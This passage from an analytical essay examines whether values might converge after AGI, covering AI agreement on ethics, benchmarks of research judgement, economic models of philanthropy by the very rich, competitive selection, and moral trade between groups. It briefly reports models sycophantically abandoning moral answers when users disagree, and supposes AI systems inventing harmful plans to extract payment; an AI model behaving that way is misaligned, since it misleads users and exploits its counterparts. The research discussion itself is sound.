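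How often models yield is still a concern. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of its "right" moral answers when told that others disagreed, although the larger GPT-4o abandoned only 13%. An adviser that yields as often as GPT-4o-mini will tend to repeat users' own opinions back to them, which could leave them as far apart as they began. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why talking to chatbots did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together.

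### Agreement from shared training

Even if capable models clearly agreed about ethics, they might agree because they had learned from the same material. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the same public websites whichever company builds the model. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains the convergence they found. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer in ways they approve of. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to follow a written set of principles. If several companies want their models to be kind, fair and inoffensive, their models will agree about many things whether or not there is any moral truth.

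Both stages seem to matter. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 14 models, comparing versions before and after post-training. Even before post-training, the models represented care, loyalty and other foundations in distinct ways that matched how people sort moral language. Post-training changed parts of this structure. One would also expect the clusters Kirgis found if each developer's post-training changed its models in a different way, though he could not establish the cause.

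A first step would be to repeat the comparisons on models that have had no post-training. If the agreement disappeared, developers' choices in post-training would be its likely cause. If it remained, it could come from overlapping training text or from moral insight, and this test would not show which.

To test why today's AI models agree about values, researchers could train several equally capable models on text from different moral traditions, with as little overlap as possible and no instruction in which values to adopt. They would then let each model reflect for increasing lengths of time and measure how much the models' views differ at each stage. If shared training explains today's agreement, the models should stay near their starting views. If good reasoning leads to particular conclusions, their views should become more similar with reflection, including on questions that none of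 their texts discussed. Convergence on a view that none of the models held at the start would be especially striking.

The models would also need to answer factual and mathematical questions on which their texts disagreed. If they could not agree on those, their failure to agree about ethics would show only that they reason badly. In another version of the test, researchers might train a model solely on text written before 1700, when few authors condemned slavery outright, and see whether reflection led it to do so. Its conclusion would be better evidence than the opinion of a modern person, whose values come from the history they are judging.

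Such experiments would be expensive, and restricting the text might leave the models too weak to reason well. Even if the models agreed, their agreement could reflect features of human psychology that every tradition shares, because all the text would still come from humans. It would therefore be stronger evidence that humans would converge than that aliens would reach the same views.

### Questions with and without a check

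A more ambitious hope is that AI will settle ethical questions as it has begun to settle long-standing problems in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026) noted the news of a proof obtained through Anthropic's model Claude. *Import AI 480* (Clark) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence turned a conjecture about quantum computing into a theorem. Bostrom suggests that human brains are poor at philosophy, which makes it natural to expect AI to make similar progress on moral problems.

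But mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. Even if an AI makes thousands of bad attempts, the checker will accept only a proof that works. Developers can also use the checker in training, rewarding a model only for valid proofs.

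An AI could use the same tools to check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, or to show that several attractive principles contradict one another. But the tools can't determine which principle to give up, and this is what Mogensen and St Jules disagreed about. Mathematics also has unprovable starting points, but mathematicians mostly accept the same ones or can state which ones a theorem depends on, whereas many moral disputes are about the starting points themselves. Without a way to check those, developers would have to reward moral arguments that people find convincing, which could produce the merely persuasive AI that Dai feared.

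AI safety research offers some evidence about how models judge questions whose answers are hard to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time. For judgements they still felt strongly confident about after discussion, the figure was 68%.

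Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. Leading models agreed between about 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 the highest, while guessing would achieve 50%. Models that did very well on other difficult tasks, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

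With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Still, the newer models' scores suggest that this kind of judgement does not improve automatically with general ability.

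Models do much better when results can show who was right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop methods of training other models to reduce ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline. In their own test, in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

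A model that matched the researchers perfectly on TASTE would show that it can predict expert opinion, but the experts could all be wrong. Baig and colleagues use expert agreement as the standard because nothing better is available. In safety research, someone can eventually carry out a proposal and see what it achieves. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects AI to take over tasks with measurable results while people continue to decide which measures are worth improving. In ethics, choosing the measure is most of the problem, and a society that chose the wrong one might never get a result that revealed the mistake.

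## Economic models of what very rich people would pay for

Moral beliefs often have only a weak effect on behaviour, as the comparisons between ethicists and other professors suggest. In a very rich society, though, a weak motive might be enough. Someone who already has everything they want for themselves can pay for a cause they care about only slightly without giving up anything they would miss.

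### When selfish wants run out

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that people can be expected to spend a larger share of their money on others as they get richer. Self-interested spending usually has steeply diminishing returns, so a third house adds less to its owner's life than the first. The returns to altruistic spending diminish more slowly, since curing the thousandth patient can do as much good as curing the first.

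A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a person's utility is

ln(c) + k·a,

where c is what they spend on themselves, a is what they spend altruistically, and k measures how much they care about altruistic spending. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while an extra altruistic dollar always adds k. So they spend on themselves until 1/c equals k, which happens at c = 1/k, and give away everything above that.

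If k is one in a million, a person stops spending more on themselves at $1 million. When they are spending only $50,000 on themselves, they value another dollar for themselves 20 times as much as a dollar given away, so they give nothing. With $1 billion, they would give away 99.9% of it. Someone with a k of one in a billion would keep all of a $1 billion fortune but give away 99.9% of a $1 trillion one. If the people making decisions after AGI are millions of times richer than people today, even those with a minuscule k could devote nearly all their resources to altruism.

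The result changes completely if there is a selfish good that never loses its appeal. Let s be spending on such a good, with a constant value of m per dollar, so that utility becomes

ln(c) + m·s + k·a.

If m is greater than k, a dollar spent on s is always worth more to the person than a dollar spent on a, so they spend nothing on altruism however rich they are. If m is two in a million and k is one in a million, they spend $500,000 on ordinary consumption and everything else on s. The outcome would be much the same if m were only 1% higher than k.

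Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies, build shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a similar case in which one person controls $100 trillion and slightly values a good that everyone cares about. The person spends $400 on basic needs, the rest on simulations of themselves, and nothing on the shared good. Coordination with other people could change that result.

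The value of extra altruistic spending might also diminish as fast as the value of extra selfish spending. If utility is ln(c) + b·ln(a), where c is spending on oneself and a is giving, a person gives away the same share of their money, b/(1 + b), at every level of wealth. That share is 5% if b is 1/19. According to the 2026 Forethought analysis, fixed shares match how people usually behave today, since those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely cut their own consumption to give more.

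| Wealth | Given away if only altruism is linear (k = 1 in a million) | Given away if a selfish linear good has twice the weight | Given away with a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| $10 million | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 0% | 5% |

Even in the most favourable column, the money goes to whatever cause the person values without limit, which could be spreading a religion or glorifying a nation. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will probably go to the wants that diminish most slowly. They see much less reason to expect those wants to be altruistic, or to include promoting the good *de dicto*.

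### What billionaires give now

Billionaires are the closest thing available to a test of these models. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what they could spend each year without getting poorer. Nobody has a full record of billionaires' giving, so the calculation starts from the estimated $190 billion that people worth more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If they give in proportion to their wealth, they give between $40 billion and $50 billion a year. Their income is a notional figure that assumes a 5% real return on $16 trillion of wealth, or $800 billion a year. $50 billion is about 6% of that.

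Newer figures give roughly the same estimate. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in March 2026, with a combined $20.1 trillion. A 5% return on that is about $1 trillion, which would reduce the share to 5% if giving had not changed. The research firm Altrata puts billionaire wealth in 2025 much lower, at $15.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). It estimates the wealth of everyone worth over $30 million at $63.8 trillion, as reported in NonProfit PRO's *Ultra High Net Worth Donors Hit Record High, Expanding Major-Gift Prospects*. Billionaires hold 24% of that total on Altrata's figures, close to the quarter that Moorhouse and MacAskill assumed.

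Giving has probably risen too. The 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before after adjusting for inflation (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026). That list leaves out MacKenzie Scott, who gave about $7 billion, and several people who gave through their foundations (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). If billionaires everywhere had increased their giving by 35%, from $50 billion to about $68 billion, they would be giving 7% of their notional income using Forbes's estimate of their wealth, or 9% using Altrata's.

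The percentage looks higher if one leaves out savings. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that philanthropy makes up 20–50% of what billionaires spend. Some of what billionaires save may go to charity later. Bradach argues in *Slow Philanthropy* that giving by the ultra-wealthy often lags behind their ambitions. Elon Musk, whose fortune passed $1 trillion in 2026, says it is very difficult to give money away "for the reality of goodness" (Fore 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard'*). If good opportunities are hard to find, AI advisers could help. But Fore also reports that American giving, though it reached a record $617 billion in 2025, grew more slowly than billionaires' wealth, which rose 16%.

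The simplest formula predicts that people give nothing until they reach a threshold and then give away everything above it. Few billionaires behave like that. Moorhouse and MacAskill find very little correlation between wealth and the share of it people give, and suspect the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. A model in which people give a fixed share fits this pattern better. Under the threshold formula, though, a billionaire whose k is one in a trillion would give nothing today and nearly everything with a million times as much money, so the data are still consistent with a change at much greater wealth. The data also don't measure how many people would buy selfish goods that do not exist yet.

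Averages also hide large differences between people. MacKenzie Scott alone made about a third of the $19.2 billion in American "megagifts" in 2025 (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America’s $19.2 billion in megagifts*). Such differences are discouraging for full convergence, but less so for partial convergence.

### Whether patient people come to own more

A billionaire who reinvests most of their income might be selfish, or might be saving to give more later. If Christiano is right that selection favours patience, people who save to give could eventually own most of the world. The economist Philip Trammell has made the related argument that, because interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience, a donor who cares about future people as much as present ones can often do more good by investing and giving later.

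Suppose everyone earns a 5% return on their wealth each year. Patient people reinvest all of it, while everybody else spends two percentage points and reinvests three. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 240 years and 90% after about 350.

This selection may be too slow to matter, because Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may make the major decisions, and make them last, before it has any effect. After 30 years, the patient group in this example would still own less than 2%. Faster economic growth would not help by itself, because the group's share depends on how much more it saves than everyone else. Among the very rich, that difference may be small. A selfish person who has run out of things to buy will also save nearly everything, and one who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to be patient.

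Patience also has to go with good values. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Neil Crawford tests Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and economists use to track competing strategies. If x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for everyone, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A group's share of the population grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. When the model contains only patient altruists and short-sighted people, the altruists eventually take over if they spread faster. Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible. He starts the altruists at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else at a rate of 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists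 after about five units of time, and the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% before declining towards zero.

Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he doubts that either group would spread faster than the other forever. Fanatics recruit well in frightening times, while altruists may find it easier to win allies because they are more willing to compromise. He adds that altruists may hesitate to take drastic action because they know they could be wrong about its consequences or about their own values. People with short-term aims may hesitate less, and can still reshape institutions for generations. His model therefore does not predict that fanatics will win, but it does show that selection can favour patient people without favouring good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention that it may be right to care less about the distant future, in which case selection would favour people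 who are mistaken.

### When competition decides

All these models assume that people have something to spare and can choose how to use it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers what would happen if they could not. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Farming is his historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone else had to move away, die or take up farming. No one chose this way of life for humanity, and no one could have chosen it with Stone Age technology.

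Something similar could happen to digital minds, which might copy themselves and edit the copies to work better. Their goals could change a little with each round until they wanted things their creators would have rejected. Assadi mentions an extreme case from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. In space, settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers might crowd out those who use some for anything else. Abundance might then be temporary. If a given amount of matter can yield only so much wealth, a growing population could eventually reduce everyone to subsistence, leaving nothing to spend on altruism.

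Christiano's partial answer is that altruists who care about the future have the same reason as anyone else to gather resources first and spend them later, so competition need not favour selfishness as long as minds can pass on their values accurately. But this works only if the competition eventually ends, because altruists who always have to keep expanding will never use their resources to help anyone.

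Assadi identifies three developments that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. Separate powers could agree not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. AGI might make the first two easier, because machines could enforce rules and preserve a set of values without ageing or forgetting.

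If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless one of these three developments happens, its probability is at least the chance that none of them happens. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of happening if the others do not. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6³, or about 22%. For that minimum to fall below 1%, each development would need a chance of almost 80%. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, and he leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

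Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Plankton species compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but none has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, the others benefit from evolving ways to counter it, which keeps many species alive. Millidge argues that competition also made humans kind, because people who band together can defeat people who fight alone. Friendship holds such groups together, and anger discourages cheating.

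He expects competition to produce values like these only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also gain from dealing with one another, meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated. Limited intelligence also helps, because people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out exactly when stealing would benefit them.

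AI systems may not meet these conditions. One might become much stronger than all the rest combined. Others might calculate the best moment to betray a partner, or read each other's thoughts so easily that they didn't need trust. Millidge thinks such systems could cooperate better than humans do without having anything a moral philosopher would recognise as values.

Several commenters on the talk thought it was still too optimistic. One distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating with someone for the benefit, which lasts only as long as the benefit does. Another pointed to how humans have treated other animals. Millidge largely agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. His argument gives some reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything people value, but much less reason to expect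 a mostly-great future, which would need more than recognisable values if the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill think.

### Great futures as a by-product of self-interest

By trading and working together, people have made humanity far richer than it was a few centuries ago, though hardly any of them were trying to make the whole world rich. They mostly sought wealth for themselves and their families. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people pursuing their own good could produce a mostly-great future in the same way.

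On some moral views, very rich people's self-interested spending could be enough to bring about a nearly best future. Suppose that only welfare matters, that more of it is always better, and that anyone who has a good experience can tell how good it is. People looking for the best lives for themselves would then tend to settle on the same experiences, and a world full of those experiences might be close to the best feasible one. Self-interest could also be enough on a much more modest view, which says the future is about as good as it can be if one's friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens to anyone else. But that view is incompatible with "no easy eutopia", because a wide range of futures would satisfy it.

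Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in the first view but don't think anyone should be confident in it. Even if it is true, existing people might be unable to have the best experiences, just as a bat cannot find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A self-interested person has little reason to create wonderful experiences that only some other kind of being could enjoy. This objection is weaker if people stop caring whether they remain the same person.

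On most other views, self-interest leaves out too much. It gives people little reason to create more happy lives, as Christiano argued, and may give them a reason to create digital servants whose lives are poor or even bad. Purely self-interested people would not protect wild nature or beauty that was valuable in itself but benefited no one. People might also turn down what is best for them. Even if pleasure is all that matters, many would refuse to become beings designed to feel as much of it as possible.

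Some valuable things are useful for almost any purpose, so people would produce them even if they didn't value them for their own sake. Knowledge, the spread of life and great feats of engineering may be examples. But people who want something only as a means tend to stop when they have enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare someone who wants to own as many books as possible with someone who wants to be well read. The second will buy plenty of books, but far fewer than the first.

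The value of a selfish future therefore depends heavily on what selfish people want. If someone fills a galaxy with blissful copies of themselves, a total utilitarian would count the happiness of every copy. If those copies produced a tenth as much happiness as the happiest minds the same resources could support, the galaxy would achieve 10% of its potential value, which is the upper end of MacAskill's estimate for a surviving future. But an owner who cared only about themselves might be just as happy to fill the galaxy with shrines, which would achieve none of its potential value.

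## Models of trade between moral views

An owner who plans to fill a galaxy with shrines might trade it to someone who would fill it with happy people, if the buyer had something the owner wanted more. Trades like this could let people with good values shape far more of the future than they originally owned.

### Ord's theory of moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to fight global poverty. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Paul gets several hundred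 dollars a year for his cause in return for a small sacrifice. Victoria would not have given that much for the poor alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

People can trade even when they hold directly opposing views on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group supporting it. Since the two donations would cancel out, both would rather send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two donations together as worth a net $500 to their own side. Each would still prefer sending the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar for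 Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side's lobbyists.

Ord scores every option on both parties' moral views. A trade is possible if some option scores higher on both views than what the parties would do without a deal, and a lottery can create such an option. Suppose two people would each score an afternoon spent working on their separate projects at 5. If they worked together on her project, she would score the result at 10 and he would score it at 4. For his project the scores would be reversed. Neither will join the other's project without a deal, but if they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 7. They could also take turns, or the winner could redirect some donations to the loser's favourite charity.

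Consequentialists have an obvious reason to trade, since most of them don't mind who does a good deed as long as somebody does it. Ord argues that people with other moral theories can gain too. Someone who believes in strict duties can't agree to break one, but if they think it wrong to make animals suffer, they presumably see some value in persuading others to stop. A virtue ethicist might hope that Paul will become more compassionate through practice, as Aristotle thought people become just by acting justly.

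### Trusting the other side

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs factual trust, which is confidence that Paul will keep his side of the deal. This trust is harder to establish than when buying fruit in a shop, because Paul will eat most of his meals out of her sight, perhaps for years. Friends may take each other's word, while strangers could ask for receipts, end the deal if the other side cheats, or each put down a deposit that they would lose by cheating. Consequentialists could be particularly hard to trust without such safeguards. Ord notes that, under most forms of consequentialism, they should break an unenforceable deal if doing so would not hurt their reputation.

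Victoria also needs counterfactual trust, which is confidence that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Shoppers rarely face this problem, because a greengrocer would not have given them the vegetables for free. But Paul may not know what he would have been eating in five years without the deal, and a contract cannot establish what would have happened without it. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who trust each other's honest judgement.

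The prospect of payment can also change how people behave. In *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), Jeff Kaufman imagines a thriving market in promises not to eat meat, where some people might eat it only so that somebody would pay them to stop. He compares them to a neighbour who talks of adding a storey that would block your view of the sea. If the neighbour really wants the storey, but less than you want the view, paying them to drop the plan leaves you both better off. If they invented the plan to get your money, they are extorting you, but you may be unable to tell whether they did.

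Ord accepts that such incentives could use up much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts they would make the trade harmful, because people would stop making offers they believed made things worse. This is less reassuring in a large market, where each buyer may get a good deal while all the buyers together give sellers a reason to behave badly. No single buyer can remove that reason by dropping out.

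### Dividing the cosmos

Two years before Ord's paper, Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) applied similar reasoning to groups competing for control of the far future. He imagined a race to build AGI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means removing most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and imposing its values on everything within reach. If each scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could offer to remove only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and to keep some of every species. If both sides score that compromise at 60, they should prefer it to the race.

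Compromise works here because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. Tomasik illustrates this with the curve

D = 100 − A²/100,

where A is the animal welfarists' score and D is the deep ecologists'. On this curve, an outcome that gives the welfarists 60 gives the ecologists 64. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning the race, the two sides could expect 80 and 20 without a deal. A standard solution in bargaining theory, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both do better than by racing, but the weaker side still gets much less.

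Aversion to risk makes compromise more attractive. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with one. If every tenfold increase matters equally to them, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give them about 5,000 each. People who value each additional unit more than the last would prefer the gamble to an even split. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable. To this person, half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half.

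The gains are much larger in the main example in Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay. Most people want a common-sense utopia, a happy and free society of a fairly familiar kind, while a minority are total utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other galaxy within reach. The Milky Way has at most about 400 billion stars, by Tomasik's figures. If humanity could affect 10²² stars, the utilitarians would give up less than one part in 20 billion. The majority would also get nearly everything they wanted if they had little use for more than one galaxy.

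Suppose the utilitarians start with a claim to 1% of every galaxy. They could offer their 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for the other 99% of every other galaxy. On their view, the deal would raise the value of the future from about 1% of its potential to nearly 100%. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this kind of trade to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money.

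The majority give up little in this deal only if they don't mind what happens in other galaxies. If they found a universe full of blissful digital minds repugnant, or wanted to preserve distant galaxies as wilderness, the utilitarians would have to offer much more or settle for less.

### Differences that would last

Some of today's reasons for trading may disappear. Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen, but people with superintelligent advisers might agree about most forecasts. Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that could last even in a technologically mature society.

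| Difference | What one group wants | What another group wants | Possible trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Resources in our own solar system | Resources anywhere | Nearby resources for a larger amount far away |
| Type of resource | Planets | Stars, for their energy | Planets for stars |
| Timing | Goods soon | Goods at any time | Goods now for claims on the future |
| Attitude to risk | A guaranteed minimum | The highest expected total | Safe resources for a larger but uncertain claim |

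Someone who values the future 3% less with each year of delay would value a galaxy in 1,000 years at less than a trillionth of a galaxy today, so a patient person could buy the future galaxy from them for almost nothing. Patient people might need centuries to own most of the world's wealth by saving more than others, but they could acquire claims to most of the distant future's resources much sooner through trade.

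Differences in attitude to risk might also last, because some risks may be impossible to remove. For example, even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. In its analysis of moral public goods, Forethought expects people with linear preferences to accept that risk and acquire most of the resources of people whose wants have diminishing returns.

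People could also bet on the answers to moral questions. In one example from Forethought's work on early agreements, Ava would be much more motivated to do good if she learned that moral realism was true, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on it. Ben agrees to pay Ava if an AI arbiter they both trust concludes that realism is roughly correct, and Ava agrees to pay Ben if it concludes the opposite. Ava then has more money in the case where she most wants to do good with it. They have to make the bet before either of them knows the answer.

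### Hybrid goods and their limits

Groups can also gain by finding a single use of resources that they both value. Suppose hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom. They might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

If both groups have linear preferences and equal shares, dividing the resources gives each of them 50% of the value it could get from the whole. A hybrid that scored 95% on both views would nearly double that. No hybrid could more than double it, because neither group can get more than 100%. If the best hybrid scored below 50% on both views, both groups would do better to divide the resources.

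If n groups hold equal shares of resources and all switch to a hybrid use that achieves a fraction h of the ideal on every view, the switch multiplies each group's value by n × h. A hundredfold gain would therefore need a single use of resources that was nearly ideal on at least 100 views. Forethought doubts that such a use will exist in most cases. It expects that large numbers of people with linear preferences could gain more by pooling resources for something they all value a little.

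A small group can much more than double the value it gets by trading with a larger group, if the larger group loses little by converting resources to the hybrid. Suppose the majority owns 99 units of resources, the minority owns one, and a hybrid scores 95% on both views. The majority loses 0.05 for each unit it converts, so it would convert up to 20 units in return for the minority's one. The minority could then get up to 19 units' worth of value instead of one. The future would be mostly great on the minority's view if it got 50, but for that the majority would have to lose less than 2% of the value of each converted unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about a similar bargain, in which people who care about digital minds pay an indifferent majority to treat them better.

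Concessions that give up little may be hard to find between groups that want similar things. In the Forethought essay, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values look closer to Bob's, but she probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia. One landscape might serve both Annie's worship and Claudia's environmental aims, whereas no act of worship can honour both Annie's god and Bob's.

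Utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best could be in the same position as Annie and Bob. If each thinks the other's favourite is nearly worthless, and no single experience scores well on both views, they have little to trade. In Tomasik's starkest case, one group wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If both have linear preferences and each item takes the same resources to make, the paperclip group values a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of getting all of them.

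### Why the starting share matters

If nobody carries out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would fall short of a mostly-great future only if the correct moral view is linear. The utilitarians in their example can get almost the whole cosmos by giving up little in return, because nobody else wants it. If many groups want as many galaxies as possible, whether for copies of themselves, shrines or different kinds of bliss, they have to compete for them. Unless they find hybrid uses that satisfy several groups well, each group's share will roughly match what it has to trade.

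Few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. That could give altruists a large share of the resources that linear groups divide among themselves. But reflection may lead many more people to linear views, and others may become so rich that only their linear wants, including selfish ones, remain unsatisfied.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess about how these effects balance out. They suggest that if one in N people has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. This implies that about one person in ten will have roughly linear preferences. For example, if N is 1,000 in a population of a million, there are 1,000 altruists and 100,000 people with linear preferences, so altruists are 0.1% of the population but 1%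 of the linear group. The guess makes sense only if altruists are no more than a tenth of the population.

Suppose that everyone starts with equal wealth and that people without linear preferences sell nearly all their claims on distant resources to people with linear preferences. With N at 1,000, the altruists would end up with about 1% of the cosmos. That is ten times what they would have without trade, but even if every altruist held the correct view, the future would achieve only about 1% of its potential. For it to achieve 50%, one person in 20 would have to hold the correct view and act on it. If only one in a million did, which is the lower limit for partial convergence, the future would achieve 0.001% of its potential. So a minority that small could bring about a mostly-great future only if its view was easy to satisfy alongside others, or if hardly anyone else had linear preferences.

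### What AI would and would not improve

AI delegates could make many more trades possible. They could search for mutually beneficial deals in far more detail than any human negotiator, while using very few resources compared with the gains.

They might also be able to enforce the deals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI enough power to do so. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would require reading an AI's goals from its internal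 workings much more reliably than people can now.

Such systems would largely solve the problem of factual trust, but the most important deals might need them before anyone had tested them properly. A great power that could take everything by breaking an agreement would have little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace, so neither could win by cheating once, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the deal. It is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but warns that one side might secretly develop a decisive technology.

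Counterfactual trust would be harder to establish. If people could read an AI's goals, they might be able to tell whether it had invented a plan in order to be paid for dropping it. But reading its goals wouldn't help if its owner, hoping to collect such payments, had made it sincerely want to do something harmful.

Some people may also refuse trades that would improve the world by their own standards. For example, a person might believe that carbon offsets do good but still think it wrong to buy them. Tomasik adds that offering people money to compromise on something they hold sacred can make them less willing to do so. They may accept, however, if the other side offers a concession on another sacred value.

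Distance would remain a problem however good the technology became. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Digital delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. Nobody could easily check whether distant galaxies were complying. He concludes that the easiest time to divide up the cosmos is before anyone sets out. A footnote to the Forethought essay likewise describes a hypothetical trade in claims and options on resources nobody has reached.

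Early deals are also risky because people would be giving up enormous resources before they had worked out what they wanted. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with very high inflation, quickly sold them for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. These safeguards would also prevent some good trades. Full convergence may need a long period of reflection, but some of the most valuable trades are possible only before that period ends.

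### Gains for the traders and value on the correct view

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish how much traders gain by their own standards from how valuable the resulting world is on the correct view. One way to measure the traders' gains is to add up the extra resources each group would have needed to do as well without trading. That total is useful to someone who doesn't know which view is correct, but it can be high even when the resulting world has little value on the correct view. The hedonists and the lovers of wisdom might each nearly double what they get, but if wild nature is what matters, their shared society could be worth very little. Even if trade increased the share of possible value achieved on the correct view a hundredfold, from one part in a million to one part in 10,000, the future would still miss 99.99% of that value.

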